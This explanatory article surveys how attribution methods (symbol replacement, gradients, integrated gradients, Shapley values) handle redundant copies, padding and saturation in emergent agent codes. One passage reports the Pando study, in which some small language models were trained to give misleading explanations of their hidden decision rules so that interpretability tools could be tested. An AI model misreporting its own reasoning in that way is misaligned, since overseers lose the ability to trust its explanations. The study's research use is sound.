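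It is harder to say whether the standard receiver uses the extra symbols. Rita and colleagues found that standard agents began to succeed only when their messages were longer than about 25 symbols. In the 2019 study, long messages from trained agents also produced more widely separated internal states in untrained receivers than most of the comparison codes did. Both results suggest that length helps the receiver, so the early symbols probably have some effect on it. But they may help only during learning, and the trained receiver may ignore them.

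The 3.33 also depends on how often replacing a symbol changes the answer, not just on how many symbols matter. Each position gets one random replacement, so a position where half of the possible replacements would change the answer counts as half a symbol on average. The 3.33 could therefore come from three or four positions that always matter or from twice as many that matter half the time.

Rita and colleagues also calculated how long the messages would be without their non-informative symbols, and found these lengths close to those of an optimal code. The shortened messages would still work only if the receiver could do without all the deleted symbols at once, which replacing one symbol at a time cannot establish. In the voted copies, the same procedure would delete all three colour symbols, leaving a message with no information about colour.

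The evidence is better for the modified pair. The impatient receiver guesses after every symbol, so Rita and colleagues could see when it first had the right answer. This took 2.74 symbols on average, and the receiver's later guesses stayed right. On average, then, the first 2.74 symbols are enough, and 2.67 symbols per message are necessary. Because these numbers are so close, the opening can contain few voted copies, which would often let the receiver recover from a replacement there. The remaining symbols, fewer than two per message, come after the receiver has the answer and could be unneeded copies or padding.

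The rise from 0.11 to 0.60 doesn't show what the standard messages contained either, because a length penalty removes any symbols the receiver doesn't need, whether they are copies or padding. The share rose further, to 0.81, when all inputs were equally common. Under the original frequencies, messages for rare inputs can stay long because they add almost nothing to the overall penalty.

### Two shuffling tests

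Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether a position in their three-position codes was necessary by shuffling it, and whether it was sufficient by shuffling the other two. The table compares their partly readable code with the one whose use of position they called inscrutable.

| Code and position | Only this position intact: attribute 1 / attribute 2 | Only this position shuffled: attribute 1 / attribute 2 | Only this position shuffled: both correct |
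|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, 1 | 1% / 3% | 89% / 69% | 61% |
| Readable, 2 | 1% / 68% | 100% / 3% | 3% |
| Readable, 3 | 89% / 1% | 1% / 100% | 1% |
| Inscrutable, 1 | 4% / 5% | 31% / 18% | 6% |
| Inscrutable, 2 | 4% / 4% | 30% / 25% | 8% |
| Inscrutable, 3 | 8% / 5% | 15% / 20% | 3% |

In the readable code, position 1 is necessary for many messages but far from sufficient for either attribute. Adding position 1 to position 2 raises accuracy on attribute 2 from 68% to 100%, and adding it to position 3 raises accuracy on attribute 1 from 89% to 100%.

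Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether position 1 resolves ambiguity by measuring cue validity, the probability of the most likely attribute value given a symbol. A symbol that always means the same value has a cue validity of 1, and one that stands equally often for two values has 0.5. Position 1 had significantly higher cue validity for attribute 2 when position 2 was less reliable than average, and for attribute 1 when position 3 was less reliable than average. The sender thus gives clearer hints in position 1 when the main symbol for an attribute is ambiguous.

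Position 2 is more ambiguous than its number of symbols suggests. It uses 96 symbols for 100 values, so if each value always had the same symbol, a reader could identify the value 96% of the time from position 2 alone. The receiver did so only 68% of the time. The published mutual information is also lower than such a code would give, so the symbol at position 2 must depend partly on something besides attribute 2.

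Chaabouni and colleagues considered whether position 1 was redundant and concluded that it wasn't, because shuffling it reduced accuracy. That is correct if "redundant" means dispensable. If it means that the information is available elsewhere, position 1 is largely redundant about attribute 2, since position 2 contains more than three quarters of the same information. Position 1 is still necessary because it also carries information that position 2 doesn't.

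The sufficiency test also underestimates what position 1 contains. The published mutual information implies that a reader who saw only position 1 and made the best guess would get attribute 2 right at least 7% of the time, but the receiver was right only 3% of the time. Shuffling fills the other positions with real symbols that describe other objects, and the receiver follows them. As with the single voted copy, the test therefore measures whether the receiver can recover an attribute from one position when the other two are misleading.

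In the inscrutable code, as in the parity code, every position is necessary for most messages and none is close to sufficient. But the inscrutable code must repeat some information about attribute 1, because its three positions contain 1.72, 1.74 and 2.16 units of it, which add up to 5.62, more than the attribute's total of 4.61. Changing a symbol can therefore matter a great deal even in a code with substantial redundancy.

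Vital and colleagues suggest that the first symbol, whose loss could reduce accuracy most, either carries more information than the others or is crucial for interpreting them.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. In 1973, David Lewis, who had described the signalling game in 1969, proposed that an event E causally depends on C if E would happen with C and would not happen without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that researchers assume this account when they interpret neural networks by changing one component and looking for a change in the output.

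Mueller illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it. In this case of overdetermination, the shattering depends on neither rock, although it would be absurd to say that neither contributed. Lewis himself noted that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so an unchanged output does not prove that a component had no causal role.

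Mueller recommends inserting a cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Whether insertion helps depends on how the receiver combines its copies. Suppose the receiver answers "blue" if any of the first three symbols is a 1. Removing one 1 from 1 1 1 changes nothing, but inserting a 1 into 0 0 0 changes the answer from "red" to "blue", which shows the role of each position. If the receiver uses a majority vote instead, insertion fails too, because it still answers "red" to 1 0 0. One rock is enough to break the bottle, but one copy is not enough to win the vote. Only replacing several positions together would reveal the vote.

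Preemption is a related case, in which one cause prevents another from acting. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if she had missed. A receiver works this way if it reads colour from position 1 and uses position 2 only when position 1 is blank. Changing position 1 to the other colour changes the answer, so a single replacement shows that position 1 matters. Changing position 2 has no effect unless the experimenter also blanks position 1. Mueller expects preemption to be easier to find than overdetermination because researchers can remove the causes they already know and check whether anything else starts to matter.

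Replacing one symbol at a time is a simple test, but it can miss some causes. Mueller argues that these misses would not be random if some kinds of information are encoded redundantly more often than others. For example, a sender on a noisy channel might repeat the most important attribute most often. Single replacements would then tend to miss that attribute.

Networks give graded outputs, so an experimenter can often detect a symbol's effect from small changes in the output, even when the answer stays the same. Suppose each voted copy adds 3 to the log-odds of its colour, the natural logarithm of the ratio of that colour's probability to the other's. Three agreeing copies give log-odds of 9, a probability of 99.99%. Flipping one leaves 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, or 95%. The probability falls by only about 5 percentage points, but the log-odds fall by two thirds. The yes-or-no test in LazImpa would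 record no effect, because the answer is the same.

Mueller accepts that causes in networks usually add up in this way, which makes each one detectable, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But if the receiver's response levels off after the first copy, changing another copy has almost no effect, even on a graded measure. Researchers also often apply a threshold to graded effects when deciding which components matter, which can discard the small effects.

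### Messages the receiver never met

All of these experiments deliver messages that the sender did not write, so the answer may change only because the message is unfamiliar, as Lowe and colleagues warn. Miglani and colleagues raise the same problem for text. Replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast, FL" gives the name of a city that does not exist in Florida, and we may learn little about the original sentence from the model's response.

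The more closely positions repeat one another, the more likely it is that changing one will produce a string the receiver has never seen. With the voted copies, the sender uses only four of the 16 possible strings, and flipping any of the first three symbols always produces one of the other 12. In the parity code, the sender uses all 16, so every edited message is one the receiver has seen before.

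Padding raises the same problem. The table of four codes assumes a receiver that ignores positions 2 and 3 of the padding code. But a trained receiver has only received zeros there, so training doesn't determine how it responds to a 1. If a 1 disrupts it, the padding will look necessary. Some of the "informative" symbols at the end of LazImpa's standard messages could be padding of this kind, especially since a receiver that reads in order processes them just before it answers.

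The objection is weaker when the receiver's answer doesn't change, because a receiver that still picks the right input out of 1,000 after an odd replacement has clearly handled it. The receivers in LazImpa also saw some unusual messages during training, because the sender sampled its symbols and a bonus encouraged variety. But such exposure may make a receiver tolerate a stray symbol, as erasure noise does, and the test would then partly measure that tolerance.

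Experimenters can make their edits more realistic. Chaabouni and colleagues used shuffles that put only symbols from real messages into each position, although the combinations may still be new. Miglani and colleagues suggest replacing correlated features as a group, such as a city together with its state. In the voted copies, changing 0 0 0 to 1 1 1 gives a familiar message and the answer "blue". Group replacement requires knowing which positions belong together, and it gives a single score for the whole group. Training with erasures, as Vital and colleagues did, makes a blank symbol familiar but produces a different receiver and possibly a different code.

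Using only familiar messages also has a drawback. The receivers of the voted and ignored copies give the same answer to every message their sender writes, and differ only on strings it never produces. This difference doesn't matter for predicting how sender and receiver will behave on a clean channel. But it does matter if the channel might corrupt a symbol, because a corrupted first symbol makes one receiver answer incorrectly and leaves the other's answer unchanged.

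## Gradient-based attribution

Replacing symbols requires running the receiver once per edit, and many edits produce messages that the sender never sends. Gradients seem to avoid both problems. A gradient measures how fast the receiver's output changes with a tiny change in one input number, and backpropagation computes the gradients for all inputs in a single pass.

Let F be the output that we want to explain, such as the probability of the correct colour, and let x₁ to xₙ be the numbers that enter the receiver. The saliency of input i is the size of its gradient, regardless of sign:

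|∂F/∂xᵢ|.

Gradient times input keeps the sign:

xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of the change in output if the input dropped to zero. Both scores depend only on the slope at the actual input. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x:

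IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα.

The network receives the baseline at α = 0 and the real input at α = 1. The scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness.

### Symbols, embeddings and baselines

Symbols are discrete, so gradients can't be computed for them directly. But a receiver usually converts each symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient can be computed for each number. Researchers then have to combine these gradients into one score per position. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes the usual saliency score for a word as the length of its gradient vector, the square root of the sum of squares. This score measures how strongly the output reacts to the word, but not in which direction. Summing gradient times input over the embedding gives a score whose sign indicates whether the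 word supports or opposes the answer.

Integrated gradients also needs a baseline that represents the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture for images and an embedding of zeros for text. They concede that the zeros do not correspond to any valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. This argument is weaker for a learned code, where the same symbol can be filler in some positions and informative in others. Symbol 10 is an example in the code that Vanderplaetse and colleagues analyzed. A receiver with a single embedding per symbol cannot make that embedding zero in one position and large in another.

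The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose the receiver takes the 0s and 1s of the voted-copies code directly as numbers, and the baseline is all zeros. A red square, 0 0 0 0, is identical to the baseline, so integrated gradients gives every position a score of zero, as does gradient times input. A blue circle, 1 1 1 1, can get positive scores. Red would then appear in the explanation only as the absence of blue. Writing the two symbols as +1 and −1 removes this asymmetry, because zero then lies halfway between them.

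A zero baseline can also give credit to padding. If a receiver computes 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4, where x₂ is a filler symbol that always equals 1, its output for every real message is 4x₁, but x₂ still receives an attribution of 4.

Another real message can serve as the baseline instead. The filler then scores zero because it is the same in both messages, and the scores explain why the receiver gave one answer and not the other. For a receiver trained with Gumbel-Softmax, the line between two real symbols also passes through blends like those it received in training. However, the scores apply only to the chosen pair of messages. For example, comparing a blue circle with a red circle gives the shape symbol a score of zero.

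### Flat regions

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the main weakness of plain gradients with a small network whose output is

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 as soon as either input is 1, so the inputs act like two copies of one fact. At x = y = 1, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, and it still returns 0 after a tiny change to either input. Both gradients are therefore 0. Setting just one input to 0 doesn't change the output either. The network is saturated: its output has reached a flat region.

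Integrated gradients with a zero baseline increases both inputs together from 0 to 1, so x = y = α. Until α reaches 1/2, the ReLU's input, 1 − 2α, is positive and each gradient is 1. After that, both gradients are 0. Each input's average gradient is therefore 1/2, and the two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues get the same split from their method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. The value entering the ReLU falls by 2, from 1 to −1, but the value leaving it falls by only 1, so DeepLIFT passes on half of each input's change.

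A score of 1/2 for each input does not prove that the inputs are redundant. The network ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, but its gradients along the same line are 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so the average is again 1/2.

| Network | Output with neither, one or both inputs at 1 | Gradients at x = y = 1 | Integrated gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 0, 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
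| ReLU(x + y − 1) | 0, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

Integrated gradients identifies both inputs in each network but cannot show whether one alone would be enough. Plain gradients do differ here, so the two methods are more useful together.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make a related point in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One internal unit contains 3 + 4 and another contains 5 + 2, and integrated gradients gives each a score of 7, although they combine different inputs. The researchers regard this as a limit on what a single number can express, not a flaw in the method.

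Integrated gradients doesn't always share credit between copies. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for the minimum of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero, it gives all the credit to the 1. A receiver that follows its strongest copy computes the maximum instead. By the same reasoning, the 3 then gets all the credit because it is larger all along the path from the baseline, even though the 1 alone would also have raised the output.

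### One message on two output scales

The choice of output matters as much as the choice of baseline. Consider a soft receiver for the voted copies, with each symbol written as +1 or −1. It computes the probabilities of blue and of circle as

p(blue) = σ(4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)) and p(circle) = σ(4x₄),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function. The score before the sigmoid is called the logit. For a blue circle, all four inputs are +1. The colour logit is 12, which gives a probability of 99.9994%, and the shape logit is 4, which gives 98.2%.

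The gradient of each probability is 4p(1 − p), which is about 0.000025 for each copy of the colour and 0.071 for the shape, almost 2,900 times as much. The receiver seems to ignore colour on this scale because the three copies together saturate the probability. The gradient of the logit is 4 at every position, so each copy appears to matter as much as the shape, and colour gets a total of 12 because it is counted three times.

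The table also includes integrated gradients, computed from a baseline of zero, and receivers for the other codes. The ignored-copies and padding receivers compute σ(4x₁) for colour. The parity receiver computes σ(4x₁x₂x₃), because ⊕ over three symbols becomes multiplication when the symbols are written as +1 and −1. Its example message is also 1 1 1 1.

| Receiver and positions | Gradient of probability | Gradient of logit | Integrated gradients, probability | Integrated gradients, logit |
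|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted copies, each of 1–3 | 0.000025 | 4 | 0.167 | 4 |
| Ignored copies or padding, position 1 | 0.071 | 4 | 0.482 | 4 |
| Ignored copies or padding, positions 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity, each of 1–3 | 0.071 | 4 | 0.161 | 1.33 |
| Shape in every code, position 4 | 0.071 | 4 | 0.482 | 4 |

On the probability scale, integrated gradients solves the saturation problem. The three copies share 0.5, the rise from an even guess to near certainty, which is close to the shape's 0.482. On the logit scale, it changes nothing for the voted copies, because their logit is a plain sum with the same slope everywhere. Colour still totals 12, which is a reasonable measure of evidence, since three symbols do push the receiver towards blue, but a misleading count of facts.

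The output probability saturates whenever the receiver is confident, with or without copies, so a tiny probability gradient is not a sign of copies. A receiver that reads colour from one symbol with a weight of 12 is just as confident, and its gradient is also tiny, at 0.000074.

The table also shows that an analyst could easily confuse copies with joint coding. The logit gradients are the same for the voted copies and the parity code, although the receiver that votes can lose any one colour symbol and the parity receiver needs all three. Integrated gradients on the probability gives 0.167 and 0.161, which are too close to tell apart in a trained network. The other two scores separate these examples, but both change with the receiver's weights, so a single value would not identify the type of code.

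Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit because probability scores are hard to compare between inputs. In their example, the output is σ(x₁ + x₂). With inputs of 50 and 0, the first input scores 0.5. With inputs of 100 and 100, it scores only 0.25, even though its value has doubled. Similarly, a colour symbol scores 0.482 when it is alone and 0.167 when it has two copies. An analyst who kept only scores above 0.3 would discard the colour in the code that repeats it. When there are more than two possible answers, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the mean contribution across all the answers.

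The equal split between the voted copies depends on using a straight-line path. If the path instead raises position 1 from 0 to 1, then position 2, then position 3, the probability scores are 0.482, 0.018 and 0.0003. The total is unchanged, but almost all the credit goes to whichever copy is raised first. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles. Shapley values also give such inputs equal credit, by averaging over all the orders.

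Copies also make the integral harder to compute, because the probability levels off early. Half of each colour copy's credit comes from the first 9% of the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 evenly spaced points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. With their formula and 20 points, the shape score is just within 5%, but the colour scores are 15% too low. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output, which would reveal this error.

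### Messages between robots

In *What are you saying?*, Meli, Morasso and colleagues applied integrated gradients to learned messages in a simulated task where three robots must reach three targets without colliding. Each robot chooses forces in four directions and, in the learned protocol, sends two real numbers to the others. The messages had no significant attribution for the robots' actions, which depended mostly on a robot's own velocity and the position of one target.

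The result could mean that the receiver makes little direct use of its messages, but redundancy could also produce it. Each robot already observes the coordinates of the others, so a message about position repeats information the receiver already has. If the receiver adds the two sources, integrated gradients divides the credit according to their weights, and the observation may get nearly all of it. A low score for the message would correctly show that the receiver relies on the observation, but it would not show that the message carries no information. Scores also shrink when a message is close to its baseline value, regardless of how the receiver uses it. Meli and colleagues define the baseline only as a neutral input for which all the outputs are equal.

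They then used causal discovery, which searches recorded time series for variables that remain dependent once other variables are known. This time they found links between different robots' messages and, for two robots, between each one's messages and the other's position and velocity. They conclude that messages influence behaviour indirectly and help these two robots, whose targets are close together, avoid colliding.

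Causal discovery has its own difficulty with copies. The test uses conditional mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another when a third is already known. If m₁ and m₂ are exact copies of the colour, then

I(answer; m₁ | m₂) = 0 and I(answer; m₂ | m₁) = 0,

because each copy leaves nothing for the other to add. Both links can disappear, even if the receiver uses both symbols. The algorithm assumes that such exact cancellations do not occur. Approximate copies, which are more likely among real numbers, would weaken the links without removing them. Meli and colleagues call their tests preliminary, and they did not replace the messages of trained robots to confirm that behaviour changes.

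### Messages in Pong and Collectors

In *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) applied several methods to the same agents. In Multi-Agent Pong, two players who cannot see each other must keep two balls from hitting a wall. In Collectors, two agents must pick up targets before they expire. At each step, each agent receives the discrete message the other sent one step earlier. In Pong, agents without messages levelled off at a reward of about 25, while agents with messages exceeded 100. Messages of one, two and three symbols worked equally well.

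During training, Wolff and colleagues regularly computed the saliency of the received message for the agent's actions. They rescaled the saliencies at each time step to run from 0 to 1 and counted a message as important if any of its values exceeded 0.8. The number of important messages rose with performance, though less clearly for longer messages. They suggest one reason is that longer messages have more values that could pass the threshold by chance. They recommend saliency only for exploration, and integrated gradients for detailed work.

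Because the rule uses only the largest value, it counts a message once, however many copies the message contains. But saturation could still cause the rule to miss the message. If we rescale the soft receiver's gradients in the same way, each colour copy scores 0.0003 on the probability scale, far below the threshold, and 1 on the logit scale. Wolff and colleagues' definition refers only to the model's "prediction" and doesn't specify which scale to use.

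Their second test replaces the whole incoming message and records the largest resulting change in the agent's action probabilities. All copies within the message change together, so they cannot compensate for one another. However, like any group replacement, the test does not score individual symbols. It also misses a message that repeats what the agent can already observe.

Wolff and colleagues checked this test by adding noise to the messages during play. In Collectors with one-symbol messages, episodes lasted an average of 231 steps without noise and 256 with noise only at the steps the test marked as insensitive. Noise at the sensitive steps cut the average to 47, the same as noise at every step. The test was less informative with four-symbol messages, where episodes lasted 99 steps without noise, 85 with noise at the insensitive steps, 83 with noise at the sensitive steps, and 76 with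 noise at every step.

To find out what the messages contained, they trained diagnostic classifiers, separate networks that try to predict a chosen fact from the messages.

| Symbols per message | Pong: which player is higher | Collectors: which target each agent will move towards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 2 | 72% | 78% |
| 3 | 71% | 79% |
| 4 | – | 66% |

These classifiers receive both agents' complete messages, so their accuracy is no higher for a fact that appears three times than for one that appears once. The second and third symbols add little about either fact. They could be copies, padding or information about something else. Training one classifier for each position would help distinguish these possibilities, but Wolff and colleagues report no results for single positions.

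A classifier for each position would still not show which positions the receiver uses. Geiger and colleagues construct a network that adds three numbers and contains a unit with the sum of the first two. A classifier can read that partial sum perfectly, but the unit's outgoing weight is zero, so the unit doesn't affect the answer. Similarly, a classifier can decode the second and third symbols in the ignored-copies code, but they don't affect the receiver's output.

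### Tests with a known answer

No published study appears to have scored attribution methods on emergent messages whose redundancy was known in advance. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) addresses a related question. It tests whether explanation methods can identify the communication channels that most influence a team's decisions, and finds that existing methods have the potential to do so. However, it attributes influence to links between agents and does not examine the symbols sent over them.

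The closest experiment with known copies comes from genetics. Shrikumar and colleagues generated artificial DNA strings of 200 letters and inserted up to three instances of a motif, a short pattern to which a protein binds. They trained a network to detect whether each of two motifs was present, so a string with three instances of one motif contains the same fact three times. A version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately divided the credit among the instances, and the scores fell into tiers according to how many there were. A low score could therefore mean a weak match to the motif or a strong match that shared credit with other instances. The experiment was not a test of redundancy, and Shrikumar and colleagues do not report how each method's errors vary with the number of instances.

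Saturation does not affect every network. When Shrikumar and colleagues used attribution scores to choose which pixels to erase from handwritten digits, integrated gradients and gradient times input performed about equally well. They take this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on that data.

The difference was larger for text. Zhou and Shah removed words from film-review sentences in order of importance and averaged the drop in the model's output over all the removals. The average drop was 0.218 for random orders, 0.327 for saliency, 0.509 for scoring each word by removing it alone and 0.525 for integrated gradients. This measure suits redundant text better than a test that removes only the top word, because deleting any one adjective from their example, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", leaves the prediction unchanged. But they did not select sentences for containing synonyms,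 so the gap between the methods may have causes other than redundancy.

A benchmark built from small codes, like the four used here, would be easy to score but might not predict how methods perform on trained codes. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) evaluated methods that attribute a prediction to combinations of inputs, first on small formal languages and then on a language model that judges whether sentences are acceptable. Performance varied widely, and success on the formal languages did not seem to carry over to natural language.

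Gradients have done better in a recent test of practical usefulness. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input has ten named fields, such as the price of a car, and each rule depends on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a misleading explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The last column of the table shows how well the agent identified the fields in the rule, taking into account both the fields it missed and those it named wrongly.

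| Tool | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, misleading explanation | Correct fields (F1), no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Four other kinds of tool | 73.3–74.9% | 74.9–75.5% | 60.2–63.2% |

The other tools, including ones that translate internal activity into words or trace circuits, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because those tools' scores depended little on whether a field belonged to the rule. Beyond what the field's name and value explained, belonging to the rule accounted for 19% of the variation in gradient scores and 56% for relevance patching, but at most about 2% for the other tools they analyzed. Several of those tools' scores depended mostly on which field was being scored.

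The gains in accuracy are modest, and each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points. A simple program built with the knowledge that the rules were decision trees, but without access to the models' internals, reached 77.1% and 78.5% in the same two settings. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any internal tool, at 81.8% against 79.4% for relevance patching. The advantage in finding the right fields is larger and more convincing.

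Copies would matter most when finding the right fields, but *Pando* does not include any because its rules use distinct fields. Its saliency scores use the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, which avoids the flat regions of the probability scale. If the input stated the price twice, a model might use either statement or both. The logit gradients should mark every statement that the model adds into its decision, but they would not show that the model could do without one of them.

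## Shapley values and explanations by sets of positions

Replacing one symbol shows what that symbol adds while all its copies are in place. To find out what it would add if some copies were missing, an experimenter has to change several positions at once. The Shapley value does this for every combination of positions and averages the results. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earn it together.

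In a message, the players are the positions. A coalition T is a set of positions that keep their original symbols while the experimenter replaces all the others. The payoff v(T) could be 1 if the receiver still gets the colour right and 0 if it doesn't. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, write the value of position i as

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

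where R runs through all n! orders of the n positions, and P is the set of positions that come before i in that order. In practice, this means starting with every symbol replaced, restoring the originals one at a time in random order, and noting how much the payoff rises when symbol i returns. The Shapley value is the average rise over all orders.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists four conditions, and only this formula meets all four. The values add up to the difference in payoff between the original message and the fully replaced one. Positions with interchangeable roles get equal values, and a position that never affects the payoff gets zero. If the payoff is the sum of two games' payoffs, each position's value is the sum of its values in those games.

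### Credit for the voted copies

Suppose the experimenter flips all three colour symbols in the voted-copies code, so that the receiver gets the colour wrong. Restoring one symbol changes nothing, because the other two outvote it. Restoring a second corrects the answer, and restoring the third has no further effect. The copy restored second therefore gets all the credit. Each copy is second in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3.

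Flipping a single symbol measures only the last step of this process, when every other symbol is already back in place. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that this step makes up 1/n of the average that defines the Shapley value. In their example, a prediction needs only one of two interchangeable representations, and both get the same positive Shapley value.

The scores change if the payoff is 1 only when the receiver gets the whole object right, which requires the shape symbol and at least two colour symbols. The shape symbol completes the answer whenever it returns third or fourth, which happens in half of the orders, so it gets 1/2. The three colour copies split the other half equally and get 1/6 each.

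A ranking of positions would then put shape far ahead of every colour symbol, although the receiver needs both attributes equally. A cut-off of 0.2 would discard colour entirely, as a cut-off on integrated gradients could. Keeping the two highest-scoring positions would preserve the shape and one colour symbol, but one colour symbol cannot win the vote if the other two are flipped. This dilution gets worse with more copies, and each of nine voted copies would score only 1/18.

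Adding up the copies' scores makes colour and shape equal again here, at 1/2 each, but this doesn't always work. Suppose the receiver answers "blue" if any of the first three symbols is a 1, and the message is 1 1 1 0, a blue square. The shape symbol now completes the answer unless it returns first, so it gets 3/4. Each colour symbol gets 1/12, for a total of 1/4. If the sender wrote the colour only once, the colour would get 1/2, so the extra copies halve its total credit even though they make it harder to lose.

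Shapley values also can't distinguish spare copies from symbols the receiver needs. Suppose the message is 1 1 and we remove a symbol by replacing it with 0. If the receiver needs only one of the 1s (OR), the first symbol restored gets the credit. If it needs both (AND), the second does. Each symbol is restored first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2 with either receiver. Integrated gradients gave the same split for two networks of this kind.

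Even a score of zero is ambiguous. In the two-symbol parity code (r, C ⊕ r), r is a coin toss and the receiver XORs the two symbols to recover C. Flipping both symbols leaves the answer correct because the changes cancel. Restoring one symbol then makes the answer wrong, and restoring the other makes it right again. Each symbol therefore contributes −1 when restored first and +1 when restored second, which averages to zero, even though flipping either symbol alone changes the answer.

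### What to put in the absent positions

Flipping is only one way to replace a symbol. SHAP, a widely used family of methods that applies Shapley values to model predictions, has two versions that fill absent positions differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) explains that the original definition was conditional, meaning that it fills those positions with values that are likely given the remaining features. Most software uses the marginal version, which takes the missing values from other examples regardless of the remaining features. The marginal version amounts to an intervention, because it can combine symbols that never occur together.

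We can calculate both for the small codes. In this table, the payoff is the probability that the receiver gets the colour right, and the scores are for positions 1, 2 and 3.

| Code | Absent symbols flipped | Absent symbols from another message | Absent symbols chosen to fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted copies | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Ignored copies | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
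| Padding | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 |
| Parity | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |

The totals are smaller in the last two columns because the receiver starts from an even guess instead of a certain error.

Conditional filling gives credit to copies that the receiver ignores. Suppose only position 2 keeps its original symbol, 0. Every real message with a 0 in position 2 also has a 0 in position 1, so the experimenter fills position 1 with a 0, and the receiver reads the right colour from it. Position 2 then gets credit even though the receiver used position 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found the same problem in general, with conditional SHAP giving large scores to irrelevant features.

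Conditional filling has the advantage of giving the receiver only messages its sender could have written. But no method restricted to real messages can separate the two copy codes, because they differ only in how their receivers treat strings the sender never writes. The scores from conditional filling describe what an observer can predict about the receiver's answer from a position. Marginal filling is better for finding which positions the receiver reads, although its scores depend on how the receiver handles unfamiliar strings. Neither method distinguishes the voted copies from the parity code.

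### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether scores of this kind can predict how a model responds when one feature changes. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete, here relative to the average output on a baseline, and linear. Linear means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions.

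The proof also assumes that the features are continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition.

A model with one input shows why the result holds. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, so that completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). The constant function f(x) = 1 gets a score of 0. So does f(x) = |2x − 1|, which equals 1 at both points but has a slope of 2 at x = 1. A score of 0 is therefore compatible both with an output that doesn't depend on the input and with one that is highly sensitive to it. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both.

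A user who sees only the scores therefore can't reliably tell apart two local behaviours, such as the output rising with this feature and the output falling with it. The worst-case probabilities of a correct verdict under each behaviour add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

A worst-case result may not apply to networks produced by ordinary training, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

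Some inferences remain reliable despite the theorems. Most methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients reliably detect sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. With ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, querying the model about 20,000 times detects a small effect over 90% of the time without false alarms, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

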